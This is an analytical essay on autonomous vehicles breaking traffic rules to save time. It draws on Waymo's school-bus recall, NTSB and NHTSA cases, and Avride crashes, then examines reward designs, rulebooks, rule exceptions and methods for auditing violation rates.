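In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described a fault that made cars stopped or stopping for a school bus set off again before the bus had switched off its red lights or pulled in its stop arm. The Tesla cars that left a red light early behaved similarly, and a policy that gives too much weight to progress might well do the same.

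Some evidence also suggests a more ordinary software fault. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November, so Waymo evidently traced the problem to something it had changed. Waymo's recall report also mentions features designed to avoid delaying priority vehicles. If one of those features made the cars move off too early, the cause was a design choice with an unintended effect. But a new release can also contain a retrained policy, so the dates alone don't rule out a learned trade-off.

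Waymo told NHTSA that every affected car had the corrected software by 17 November. When it announced the recall on 5 December, it said it believed the fix was sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026), and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to that investigation, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026) reported.

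On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a check on whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the software fix of 17 November 2025, though it has not made the total public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The fix didn't eliminate the problem. It is unclear whether it helped, because the faulty software had been on the road for only about three months before the fix, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If NHTSA's count covers most of that year, most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it had halved the rate.

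Waymo responded that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but not every observed violation leads to a citation. In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but issued no ticket because the car had no driver, according to Popular Science.

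### A wrong answer from a remote operator

One of the Austin incidents has a much clearer explanation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

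The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary.

The immediate cause was therefore a remote operator's mistake. A policy that put saving time first would probably not have stopped to ask for help. The software also contributed, because it could not confidently interpret a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight, and Waymo's procedure allowed the car to pass the bus after a single wrong answer. Changing the penalty for passing a bus would not have corrected the operator's answer or the procedure.

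Five human drivers also passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo's agent had answered. A policy trained on recordings of such drivers could learn to do the same, though nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the Waymo's policy did.

A misread traffic light may explain another Waymo case. The Dallas Observer reported in *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* that a video in May 2026 appeared to show one of the company's cars running a red light in Dallas, and that Waymo said the light "was heavily dimmed". If so, the car lacked good information, but this is Waymo's own explanation.

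Other violations have no public explanation yet. The NTSB is reviewing incidents in which cars passed lowered railway-crossing arms in Austin and one in which a car drove the wrong way on a university campus, according to Talk1370. NHTSA has reported at least 13 cases of Waymo cars entering active construction zones, which led the company to stop driving on highways for a time, according to Popular Science.

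### Assertive driving at Waymo and Avride

In late 2025, Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive", which he considered necessary for operating at scale in San Francisco's busy traffic.

This is evidence of a deliberate change in driving style, but much assertive driving is legal. A car that takes its turn promptly at an all-way stop is more assertive than one that waits for everybody else, and it follows the rule more closely. The change could make violations more likely if Waymo achieved it by giving more weight to progress, but would be less of a concern if Waymo rewarded better timing at junctions. Ludwick's remark does not show which method Waymo used. The school-bus violations came to light at around the same time, but the timing is not evidence of a connection.

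On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 200 vehicles from Avride, whose cars carry passengers for Uber in Dallas. The evaluation followed 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. NHTSA investigators wrote in the *ODI Resume* (2026) on Avride that the crashes "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence" and might also be traffic violations.

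The investigators had watched videos of every crash. Some showed cars changing lanes into the path of vehicles right beside them, possibly because the policy accepted too much risk for the sake of progress. Others showed cars hitting stationary objects that stuck out into the lane, which saves no time and looks more like poor perception or planning. "Assertiveness" describes how the driving looked on video, and a bad reward, a missed vehicle or a poor prediction of the other driver's behaviour could each produce it.

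A trained operator was also in the driver's seat during every crash and did not prevent it. Avride says that most of the crashes happened at low speed and that the actions of other road users led to many of them.

### Low crash rates alongside repeated violations

Waymo's cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers. The strongest comparison from 2025 is a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The researchers, who work for Waymo, compared the crash rates of its driverless cars with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. They found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries, 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

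The figures for human drivers depend on estimates of how many crashes go unreported, but those estimates alone are unlikely to explain differences this large in injury crashes. The distance of 56.7 million miles is too short for a conclusion about deaths. US drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected over that distance.

Good evidence of a low crash rate exists only for Waymo, not for Tesla. According to The Next Web, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in their first months, a rate that Electrek estimated at about four times that of human drivers. With so few crashes, random variation alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about two to seven. The estimate also depends on whether the human figure includes crashes as minor as those a robotaxi company must report. Tesla has claimed that FSD is far safer than human driving,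 but Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading.

Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with its record of illegally passing stopped school buses because most violations do not end in a crash, and most crashes have other causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet has 0.8, because it has no drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The fleet also illegally passes one stopped school bus per million miles, and one pass in 200 injures somebody. That adds 0.005 injury crashes per million miles, for a total of 0.805. The violations would have to be 640 times as frequent for the fleet's injury crash rate to match that of human drivers.

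A crash rate is therefore a poor test of whether a car obeys rules that guard against rare events. A run of violations without a crash also does not prove that they were safe. Even if none of the 23 incidents documented in Austin by January 2026 ended in a collision, that record would be statistically compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12% per pass.

A low crash rate isn't evidence against a learned trade-off between obeying traffic rules and benefiting the occupant, because a policy that is better at avoiding other vehicles can gain more reward from running red lights. A skilled policy with a weak penalty for violations would have few crashes and many violations.

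The violation counts also don't include a comparison with human drivers. On East Oltorf Street, more human drivers than robotaxis passed the bus, but one street isn't enough to establish which group breaks the law more often. Comparing their violation rates would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered as well as how many it passed.

### No case demonstrates a learned trade-off

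None of these cases shows that a policy learned to break a rule because doing so earned more reward. Designers chose the rolling stops of 2022 and the extra speed in Mad Max mode. The incident of 12 January resulted from a remote operator's answer, and Waymo attributes the Dallas red light to a dimmed signal. For the rest, including most of the school-bus violations and everything in the Avride file, no single cause can be identified from the public evidence.

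The best candidates for violations caused by a reward that favours the occupant are the Tesla cars that stopped at a red light and then drove through it, and the Waymo cars that stopped for a bus and left too soon. Both had detected some reason to stop and saved time by leaving early. Illegal parking is another candidate, since parking near a door can save the passenger a walk. Waymo received at least 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, according to Popular Science, but a ticket doesn't show whether the policy learned to stop there or Waymo's pick-up rules allowed it.

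Vehicle logs could provide much stronger evidence for or against a learned trade-off. Such a trade-off would be the most likely explanation if Tesla's cars correctly identified the lights they ran, and left early more often at junctions with long red phases than at otherwise similar junctions with short ones. It would not be the most likely explanation if the cars had mostly logged those lights as green. The companies hold the logs, so the lack of a demonstrated case is only weak evidence that learned trade-offs are rare.

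## Objectives that rank rules above travel time

A developer does not need proof from the road before changing an objective that lets saved time outweigh violations. In the red-light example, the car loses 0.05 points for each second it waits and a penalty L of 1.6 points if it runs the light. Raising L only makes the car wait longer before it crosses. Researchers have proposed deeper changes: limiting violations directly, ranking the rules, scoring rules with logical formulas, and counting harm to other people.

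### Limiting how often the car breaks a rule

A constrained objective takes violations out of the sum. The designer chooses a limit d, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected progress among those whose expected violations are at or below d. A common way to solve this problem brings the penalty weight back, but lets training set it. After each batch of drives, the training software applies the update

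L ← max(0, L + η × (violations − d)),

where "violations" is the average number in that batch and η is a step size. L rises while the policy breaks the rule more often than the limit allows and falls when it breaks the rule less often. Taking the maximum with zero stops L from becoming a reward for violations.

Suppose each batch contains 1,000 red lights, of which 900 last 30 seconds, 90 last a minute and 10 last two minutes. The designer allows one violation per 100 lights (d = 0.01) and sets η to 1. When L is 1.6, the car runs all the lights that last a minute or more, which is 0.1 violations per light, so each update adds 0.09 to L. After ten updates, L is 2.5 and the car also waits at the one-minute lights. It still runs the ten two-minute lights, which is exactly the allowed 0.01 violations per light, so L stops rising.

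The designer did not have to guess the 2.5. The limit is also easier to discuss than a penalty weight, because people outside the company can form an opinion on "one red light in a hundred" but not on a penalty of 1.6 points. If the car moves to a town with longer lights and the developer keeps training it there, L rises again even if nobody notices the problem.

However, the limit applies to an average, so the car can obey the 990 lights where waiting loses little time and run all ten where it loses the most. The same would happen with other numbers, because a policy that maximises progress uses its permitted violations where each one saves the most time. If the ten long lights were all outside the same school, people there would see the car run the light every time, although its average was within the limit. A single limit for all rules makes this problem worse, because a car that always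 obeys stop signs can then run more red lights. Separate limits for each rule and each type of place reduce it.

Setting d to zero does not fully solve the problem. L can then only rise, and after another 300 updates it reaches 5.5 and the car waits at every light in training. But if the car later meets a signal that is stuck on red for four minutes, waiting loses 12 points and crossing loses 6, including the crash risk, so crossing still scores higher. A limit of zero also works badly with imperfect sensors. If the car misreads one light in 10,000, it keeps committing a few violations even if it stops at every light it reads as red, and L keeps growing until the car brakes at green lights or never sets off.

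### Ranking the rules

A rulebook that ranks traffic rules above travel time does not let a faster trip make up for a worse violation. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) define a rulebook as a set of rules in order of priority, each with a measure of how badly a possible outcome violates it. They developed the idea for self-driving cars at nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. To compare two outcomes, the software starts with the highest rule, and a lower rule matters only if the outcomes tie on every rule above it. The order can be partial, so a designer who cannot decide between two rules may leave them unranked. Censi and colleagues also worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing priorities, which would matter to a company adding the rules of a new country.

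A small rulebook for the red-light example might have three rules:

1. Avoid crashes.
2. Obey traffic lights.
3. Save time.

| Plan at a two-minute red light | Risk of a crash | Lights run | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | none | 0 | 120 seconds |
| Cross through a gap in the traffic | 1 in 200 | 1 | none |
| Cross an empty road | none | 1 | none |

Waiting ranks above crossing through traffic because of the first rule, and above crossing an empty road because of the second. Even a two-hour delay would not change either result. Delay matters only when the car chooses between plans that tie on the other rules, such as two legal routes.

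This strictness causes trouble when risks are small. A parked car is less likely to crash than a moving one, so taken literally, the first rule would keep the car parked. The car would also stop when its perception is uncertain. If a light is 1% likely to be red, driving on carries a 1% risk of breaking the second rule, while stopping loses only time. A car with this rulebook would therefore stop at any probability above zero, whereas for the research taxi that took spoken requests, stopping scored higher than driving on only above about 50%.

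The designer therefore has to set tolerances, for example by treating all crash risks below one in a million per junction as equal. These tolerances trade off safety against time, but the designer sets them once and openly, and the car can't widen them when its passenger is in a hurry.

Rulebooks are also hard to combine with reinforcement learning, which normally needs a single number as its reward. A weighted sum can reproduce a ranking if the penalty for breaking a rule always exceeds the total that can be lost on everything ranked below it. If a drive lasts at most an hour, waiting can lose at most 180 points, so L has to exceed 180. If the drive can include 20 red lights, the penalty for breaking the rule above them has to exceed 20 × 180 + 180 = 3,780 points. Another rank with 20 possible violations raises the figure to about 79,000, and the network has to learn from penalties that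 large while still distinguishing differences of 0.05. The weighted sum also departs from a strict ranking when outcomes are uncertain, because a one in 10,000 chance of losing 180 points counts for less than a second of waiting. That may be an advantage, since it lets the car tolerate tiny risks.

Abouelazm and colleagues organised the reward in *Balancing Progress and Safety* as a hierarchy inspired by rulebooks, then turned it into a weighted sum, with weights of 1 for progress, 0.25 for driving style and 0.0625 for comfort. They note that rulebook designers often rank progress last, but they chose not to because a policy trained that way might learn to stay parked. However, the per-step reward for driving at top speed equals the penalty for breaking a traffic rule, so progress can still offset violations, which a rulebook is supposed to prevent.

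Another option is to apply the ranking after training. The policy generates several paths, and a separate program picks the best one according to the rulebook. This avoids the problem of huge weights, but it works only if at least one of the paths is legal and safe, and a policy trained mainly for speed might not generate one.

### Turning a traffic rule into a formula

A rulebook needs a way to measure how badly an outcome breaks each rule. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, can provide one. A simple red-light rule looks like this:

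G(the light is red → the car is behind the stop line).

G means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if … then". Signal temporal logic, a version for continuously changing quantities, also gives each drive a robustness score, which is positive if the drive satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. For this rule, robustness could be the car's smallest distance from the stop line while the light is red. A car that stops two metres short scores +2, and one that ends up five metres past the line scores −5. This score changes as the car approaches the line, unlike a fixed penalty for crossing, so the policy can learn from near misses. The formula does not include how long the car waits.

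Writing the rule this precisely also exposes its gaps. The formula counts a violation when a car enters the junction on green and is still there when the light changes, even though this is usually legal. The designer has to add a condition about when the car crossed the line. Most of the Tartu policy's recorded red-light violations in CARLA occurred because two definitions differed on a similar point.

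Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, used robustness as a reward for three rules of the German motorway, which they ranked in this order:

1. Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.
2. Stay in the rightmost lane where a sign forbids overtaking.
3. Do not drive faster than the traffic to the left, unless that traffic is queuing or moving slowly.

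The study leaves out the speed limit because ordinary planning software can reject paths that exceed it, and focuses on violations that a car has to anticipate. A planner that looks two seconds ahead cannot reliably prevent a violation 2.1 seconds away. For example, a car may legally start to overtake a long lorry and then find a no-overtaking sign ahead, with no room to move back.

Huang and colleagues therefore trained a network to estimate the future reward from any position on the road. A conventional planner generated two-second paths and used the estimates to choose between them. The team trained the network on 100 scenes from drone recordings of German motorways, adding a no-overtaking sign to each scene because the recordings had none.

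In a test scene with a sign at 300 metres, the planner without learning could detect the sign from at most 50 metres away, and its rule score began to change at that distance. The network's estimates began to change about 70 metres before the sign, and earlier in the left lane than in the right. The extra 20 metres give a car travelling at 25 metres per second another 0.8 seconds to respond. Some of this gain may come from better information, since the network received the positions of signs up to 100 metres away.

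There is little evidence that the method improves driving. Huang and colleagues present training curves and maps of the network's estimates, but no violation rates, and the estimates for the third rule were unstable. They also trained each rule separately, so the ranking was never tested on a conflict between rules. Each training run gave the rule a weight of 10 and progress a weight of 8. The reward therefore trades compliance against progress, though the weights don't show the exact rate because the two terms use different scales. If such a reward were used at a red light, the length of the wait would affect the progress term but not the rule term.

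### Scoring a car on the UK Highway Code

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, by Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), takes a similar approach to the UK Highway Code. It uses first-order logic, which states conditions about objects and their properties, instead of temporal logic. The policy is a model that takes a camera image and a text description of the car's state, and outputs throttle and steering. It first learned to imitate a rule-based driving program on about 20,000 images from CARLA. In the reinforcement learning stage, it proposed several actions for each image, and the software predicted where each action would take the car and checked the result against three rules:

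- Drive at a speed that suits the conditions.
- Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.
- Give way to pedestrians and cyclists in certain situations, such as when turning into a road that a pedestrian is waiting to cross.

Each rule that applies scores +1 if the car obeys it and −1 if it doesn't. The reward is the average of these scores, plus a small bonus for the share of rules obeyed, minus the squared difference between the car's action and the expert's. It has no term for travel time.

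The first of these rules, that drivers should adapt their speed to the conditions, is vague because the Highway Code can't give a number for every situation. Dagda and colleagues assigned a speed to each relevant condition, covering the road layout, other road users, weather and visibility, and used the lowest as the limit. A car that never exceeds this limit obeys the researchers' interpretation of the rule, but a court might interpret it differently.

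They tested the policies on about 3,600 new images. The share of checks passed rose from 92.9% after imitation to 97.6% with the best of three reinforcement learning methods. Each rule's score runs from −1, if the car broke the rule every time it applied, to +1, if the car always obeyed it.

| Rule | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
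| Giving way to vulnerable road users | −1.00 | 1.00 |

On icy roads, the imitating policy passed the speed check only 43.6% of the time, which Dagda and colleagues attribute to demonstrations that did not always comply with the rules. After reinforcement learning, the policy passed every time, which is good evidence that an explicit rule can correct violations learned from an expert.

The perfect score for giving way is less convincing. The car passes that check if it starts to slow down, so a policy that brakes more often will pass more often. The best policy braked in 38.7% of its decisions on straight roads, compared with about 30% for the other two methods. When the researchers retrained it without the giving-way rule in the reward, it broke that rule only 6.1% of the time, compared with 100% for the imitating policy. Removing one of the other two rules instead led to similar violation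 rates, 5.4% and 4.4%. The policy probably learned most of its giving way from rewards for driving slowly and keeping its distance, rather than from a rule about pedestrians.

Errors in perception could also hide violations. A separate vision model determines from the image which rules apply. If it misses a pedestrian, the giving-way rule isn't applied and the car receives no penalty for driving on. The test seems to rely on the same vision model, so it would miss the violation too. The test also scores predicted actions on recorded images, so those actions never affect what the car encounters next.

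The reward does not rank its rules. If only one rule applies, breaking it lowers the reward by 2.05 points. If all three apply, the loss is averaged across them, so breaking one lowers the reward by only 0.68 points, whether that rule protects pedestrians or sets a recommended gap. The reward therefore does not indicate which rule matters more when a car has to break one of two.

In the red-light example, the car would lose no reward by waiting. But just one of the three rules involves a red light, and it applies only when a pedestrian is at the crossing. At an empty junction, the car would stop only because the expert did.

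### Counting harm to other people

Formulas for traffic rules leave out harm that no rule covers, such as making another driver brake by pulling out legally. A designer can add such harm to the objective. In the red-light example, counting injuries to people outside the car raises the longest wait the car will accept from 35 to 42 seconds. To make the car wait through a 60-second light without changing L, their injuries would have to count about 3.6 times as much as the occupant's. On an empty road, no multiple is high enough because there is nobody to injure, so counting harm to others can supplement traffic rules but not replace them.

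Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, turns the balance between the car and others into a single adjustable angle α:

total score = cos α × own score + sin α × effect on others.

The car's own score rewards progress, speed and arrival, and penalises collisions and delay. The car's effect on others is positive when it slows near a junction to let other cars through, and negative when it makes them brake. An angle sets how much each counts. At 0° only the car's own score counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the effect on others counts. This weighting comes from a measure in social psychology of how people divide benefits between themselves and others.

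Koev used this score to guide inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The demonstrations came in equal parts from simulated drivers trained at 0°, 45° and 90°, so they did not favour any one style. An extra term in the training loss pulled the inferred reward towards the score for the chosen angle. Koev then tested the resulting policies at a simulated junction without traffic lights.

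| Chosen angle | Collisions | Arrivals | Ran out of time | Measured angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% | 0° |
| 45° | 23% | 46% | 32% | 30° |
| 90° | 11% | 1% | 88% | 131° |

The 90° car had the fewest collisions because it was stationary 71% of the time. But a driver can evidently score well for giving way and still crash. The simulated driver that supplied the 90° demonstrations never reached its destination, yet it collided in 29% of drives, as often as the selfish one.

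Koev calls the angle inspectable because an auditor can calculate it from the two scores a policy earns, as in the last column, and compare it with the angle the developer claims to have chosen. The 45° policy measured 30°, so it was more selfish than intended. But Koev's definition of harm counts only other vehicles, so a policy could measure 45° while cutting off cyclists. He suggests adding separate terms for vulnerable road users, with weights that outsiders can also inspect.

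In the red-light example, with L unchanged, a car at 0° would run the light after 35 seconds and a car at 45° after about 55. The car at 45° would wait longer than the 42 seconds under the objective that counts everyone's harm in full, because cos 45° also reduces the value of the car's own time relative to L. A car at 90° would wait forever, but it would also have no reason to move when the light turned green.

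### When breaking a rule is safer

The main objection to ranking rules above travel time is that good drivers sometimes break rules. A driver might cross a solid line to avoid a child, or roll past a red light because the lorry behind can't stop. A car that never broke a rule would cause some crashes that a person would have avoided.

A European Commission expert group took this objection seriously in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). It described traffic rules as a means to road safety rather than an end in themselves, and recommended studying when to change a rule, when to let an automated vehicle break it, and when to hand that decision to a human.

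Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) followed up this recommendation in *Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, using speeding and mounting the pavement as examples. They argue that existing traffic rules do not suit automated vehicles, but that writing a separate traffic code for them would be a mistake. They want governments to define "ethical goal functions" with the help of citizens, and developers to optimise their cars for these goals. Companies would then no longer decide alone how much safety is worth. However, a goal function that adds up safety and travel time has the same weakness as any other weighted reward.

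Reed and colleagues argue for exceptions to traffic rules when breaking a rule reduces risk. A rulebook can allow these exceptions without letting a vehicle break rules to save time. The three-rule example already does this, because it puts avoiding crashes first, obeying traffic lights second and saving time third.

| Situation at the red light | Crash risk if the car waits | Crash risk if it crosses | What the car does |
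|---|---|---|---|
| A lorry behind cannot stop in time | 1 in 5 | 1 in 200 | Crosses |
| The road is empty and the light has been red for two minutes | none | none | Waits |
| The road is empty and the passenger is late for a flight | none | none | Waits |

A weighted sum would also let the car escape the lorry, but if L were low enough, the car would also cross in the other two situations.

In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a rulebook in a reward that changes with the situation, so that the policy can learn when a controlled violation is necessary. In an earlier thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Qin (2023) reports that policies with a rulebook in their reward outperformed those without one in CARLA. But Qin questions how well the method works at higher speeds and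 with larger rulebooks, and suggests automating the choice of the reward's coefficients. Someone had to choose these numbers to turn the ranking into a reward, as with the reward by Abouelazm and colleagues.

A safety exception can become a loophole. Suppose a car approaches an amber light at full speed. By the time the light turns red, braking hard might cause the car behind to hit it, so the rulebook lets it cross. If the software applies the rulebook only at that moment, a policy can save time by regularly creating such emergencies. Applying the rulebook to the whole approach closes the loophole, because slowing down earlier would have avoided both the crash risk and the violation. Huang and colleagues tried to solve the same problem of foresight.

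Some exceptions to traffic rules exist to keep traffic moving, not for safety. If a broken-down van blocks the lane, waiting behind it may be safe, but the car could be stuck there for hours. The Highway Code deals with this by allowing drivers to cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle when it is safe. A designer can write the same condition into the rule. The exception then depends on whether the lane is blocked, which other people can check, and not on how much time the passenger would save.

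### Whether speeding with the traffic is safer

Speeding is a harder test because many drivers believe that matching faster traffic is safer than obeying the limit, and Tesla wants its speed margin in Europe so that its cars can keep up with surrounding traffic. If those drivers are right, a rulebook that puts safety first should let the car speed.

The belief has some support in old research. Solomon (1964), in *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle*, found that cars driving much faster or much slower than average on US rural roads were involved in more crashes. But many of the slow cars may have been slowing to turn or for traffic ahead, which is dangerous for other reasons. When West and Dunn (1971) excluded turning vehicles, much of the extra risk for slow cars disappeared.

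In *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement*, Kloeden, McLean and colleagues (1997) compared the speeds of cars that had been in injury crashes in Adelaide's 60 km/h zones with those of other cars at the same places. Above 60 km/h, the risk of such a crash roughly doubled with every additional 5 km/h. Below 60 km/h, they found no statistically significant difference in risk, so the study does not support speeding up to avoid driving slower than other traffic.

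A well-known rule of thumb from the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson is that fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of average traffic speed. The World Health Organization still uses this relationship in its fact sheet on road traffic injuries, where it estimates that a 1% rise in average speed increases the risk of a fatal crash by 4%.

Driving 10 km at 60 km/h instead of 50 saves two minutes. If all traffic sped up this much, the fourth-power rule implies 1.2⁴, or about 2.1 times as many fatal crashes. The true figure may be lower on city streets. *The Power Model of the Relationship between Speed and Road Safety* (Elvik, 2009) estimates an exponent of 2.6 for fatal crashes on urban roads, though with wide uncertainty. Even with that exponent, saving two minutes would mean about 60% more fatal crashes.

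These estimates describe the speed of traffic as a whole and mostly human drivers, so they don't give the risk for one automated car. Faster reactions help, but the car still needs distance to brake. An automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops from 50 km/h in about 18 metres. From 60 km/h, it would still be travelling at about 35 km/h at that distance and would hit a pedestrian standing just beyond that point.

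Large speed differences can still be dangerous, especially on motorways, where other drivers have to brake or change lanes around a slow car. The evidence from city streets doesn't settle how much risk a car adds by keeping to the limit there. But if many automated cars match a median speed above the limit, they help to keep it there, while a car at the limit slows some of the cars behind it.

A rulebook could let the car briefly exceed the speed limit when the car estimates that this would prevent a crash, for example by getting it clear of a vehicle drifting into its lane. The rulebook would not let the car routinely exceed the limit without evidence that speeding reduces risk on that road. Even where driving at the limit is dangerous, the car may be able to move to a slower lane or let others pass. The rulebook would rank either option above speeding if it reduced the risk as much, because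 neither breaks a rule.

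## Auditing a driving policy for rule-breaking

An audit can show outsiders how a car drives, which they cannot learn from a developer's claim that its objective ranks traffic rules above travel time. The auditor picks a traffic rule, counts how often the car could have broken it and how often it did, and compares that rate with the rate for human drivers on the same roads. The auditor needs further tests to find out why the car broke the rule.

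### From a traffic rule to a violation rate

To check for red-light violations, the auditor needs a rule monitor, a program that reads a driving log and flags every violation. The log has to record the positions of the car's front bumper and the stop line, and the colour of the light, perhaps ten times a second. The monitor flags any moment when the bumper crosses the line on red.

Auditors should take the traffic light's colour from the signal controller or a separate camera. A monitor that relies on the car's own reading misses the violation when the car runs a red light it has mistaken for green. The Highway Code checks by Dagda and colleagues share this weakness.

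The auditor then counts the car's opportunities to break the rule. A car that stops behind another vehicle at a red light has no chance to run it, so that approach should not count. Suppose a car meets 10,000 red lights, is stuck behind another vehicle at 6,000 of them and runs 8 of the other 4,000. Its violation rate is 0.2%, not the 0.08% that comes from dividing by all 10,000. If a supervising driver brakes just before the line, the auditor has to check whether the software was planning to cross.

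The audit also needs to measure human drivers in the same way, at the same junctions and in similar conditions. In an invented example, people and a driving system both run 1 in 1,000 red lights at quiet junctions and 5 in 1,000 at busy ones. If the system meets 80% of its red lights at quiet junctions and people meet 40% of theirs there, the system's overall rate is 1.8 per 1,000 and people's is 3.4. The system appears to run red lights about half as often as people, although their rates are the same at each type of junction.

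Company data often has this problem. Tesla separates its European safety figures by type of road and by whether a person or FSD was driving. It acknowledges that the fleet-wide comparisons do not control for congestion, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, any of which could affect when drivers switch the system on. A comparison of traffic violations would need to control for these factors too.

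### How the definition changes the count

Even a simple rule needs legal detail before a computer can check it. The safe-distance rule that Huang and colleagues used refers to a paragraph of the German traffic code and an article of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Its formula gives the car a fixed time to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in. Without that exception, the monitor would count the other driver's manoeuvre as a violation by the car. The researchers had to drop some exceptions from another rule, on passing faster than the traffic to the left, because their recordings lacked the necessary lane markings and ramps, and a monitor with missing exceptions will flag some legal driving.

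The Tartu policy's results in CARLA, which has a published red-light monitor, show how much an audit depends on its definition of a violation. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports that about 18 of the 110 flagged violations the researchers watched were the detours through the oncoming lane.

The check in the Tartu training simulator would have flagged none of the 110 cases, so an auditor who used the developer's monitor would have missed those dangerous crossings. CARLA's total includes them, but it also includes about 92 cases of a car caught by a changing light. Auditors therefore have to watch a sample of the recordings, including some that the monitor did not flag.

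### Changing what the car gains

A policy that has learned to break traffic rules to save time should break them more often when doing so saves more time. How often the car misreads a traffic light should not depend on the time saved. An auditor can therefore distinguish deliberate rule-breaking from misreading by varying the time saved and keeping everything else the same, for example on a test track where the auditor controls the signal.

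The following numbers are invented. Two policies each make 10,000 approaches to lights with three different waiting times.

| Wait at the light | Violations by policy A | Violations by policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 60 seconds | 9 | 11 |
| 120 seconds | 31 | 13 |
| Total | 42 | 36 |

Policy A's violations rise more than fifteenfold as the wait gets longer. If its true rate were the same at all three lights, counts this uneven would occur in fewer than one audit in a million. Policy B's counts are about as even as counts of that size ever get. Reporting only the totals would hide this difference between the policies, because the totals are close enough that the gap between them could be chance.

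Policy A's pattern suggests a learned trade-off, but it could also arise because a car that waits longer has more time to misread the light. If a misreading were equally likely in every second of waiting, the 42 violations should split into about 6, 12 and 24. The actual counts rise more steeply, but chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large in about one in 15 audits. The test is therefore much stronger evidence against a constant rate per approach than against a constant rate per second. More approaches would help distinguish the two explanations, as would logs of the colour the car detected.

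On public roads, a car might run a red light after a long wait for other reasons. Long waits are common at big junctions with several sets of signals, where the lights are harder to read. The designer may also have programmed the car to treat a light as broken after a certain time, or a remote operator may have told it to go. An auditor can control for the difficulty of reading the lights by comparing the car's behaviour at the same junction at hours when the red phase is longer or shorter. The company's documents and message logs should show whether there was a programmed time limit or an operator's instruction.

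Policy B's flat pattern suggests errors unrelated to saving time. It could still result from a trade-off, because a policy that cannot predict the length of a wait cannot respond to it. The policy might also be avoiding the discomfort of braking, which is the same at all three lights, or its red-light penalty might be so low that saving even 30 seconds outweighs it whenever the junction is empty. Varying the cross traffic would test the last possibility.

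An auditor can also test the effect of lateness, but only if the policy receives an arrival time or a similar input. Otherwise, lateness is a useful control, because if violations rise on "late" trips, something else about those trips must have changed.

A style setting is easier to test. The auditor picks the fast or calm setting at random before each run, then drives the same route. Letting ordinary drivers choose would bias the comparison, since they may pick the fast setting on busy mornings. If the car runs more red lights in the fast setting while detecting them equally well, the setting affects its compliance with the lights as well as its speed, whether or not the designer intended that.

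### Telling a trade-off from a misreading

An auditor can settle many cases from the logs by comparing the light's true colour with the colour the car recorded. In borderline cases, where the car was unsure of the colour, the objective helps determine whether it stops, as with the research taxi.

European rules on intelligent speed assistance (EUR-Lex, 2023) make a similar distinction between the "applicable" speed limit, which is the legal maximum, and the "perceived" limit, which the car's system has obtained. If a car is doing 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone and its perceived limit is 50, it has the wrong information. If its perceived limit is 30, the auditor should look for a setting or trade-off that explains the speeding.

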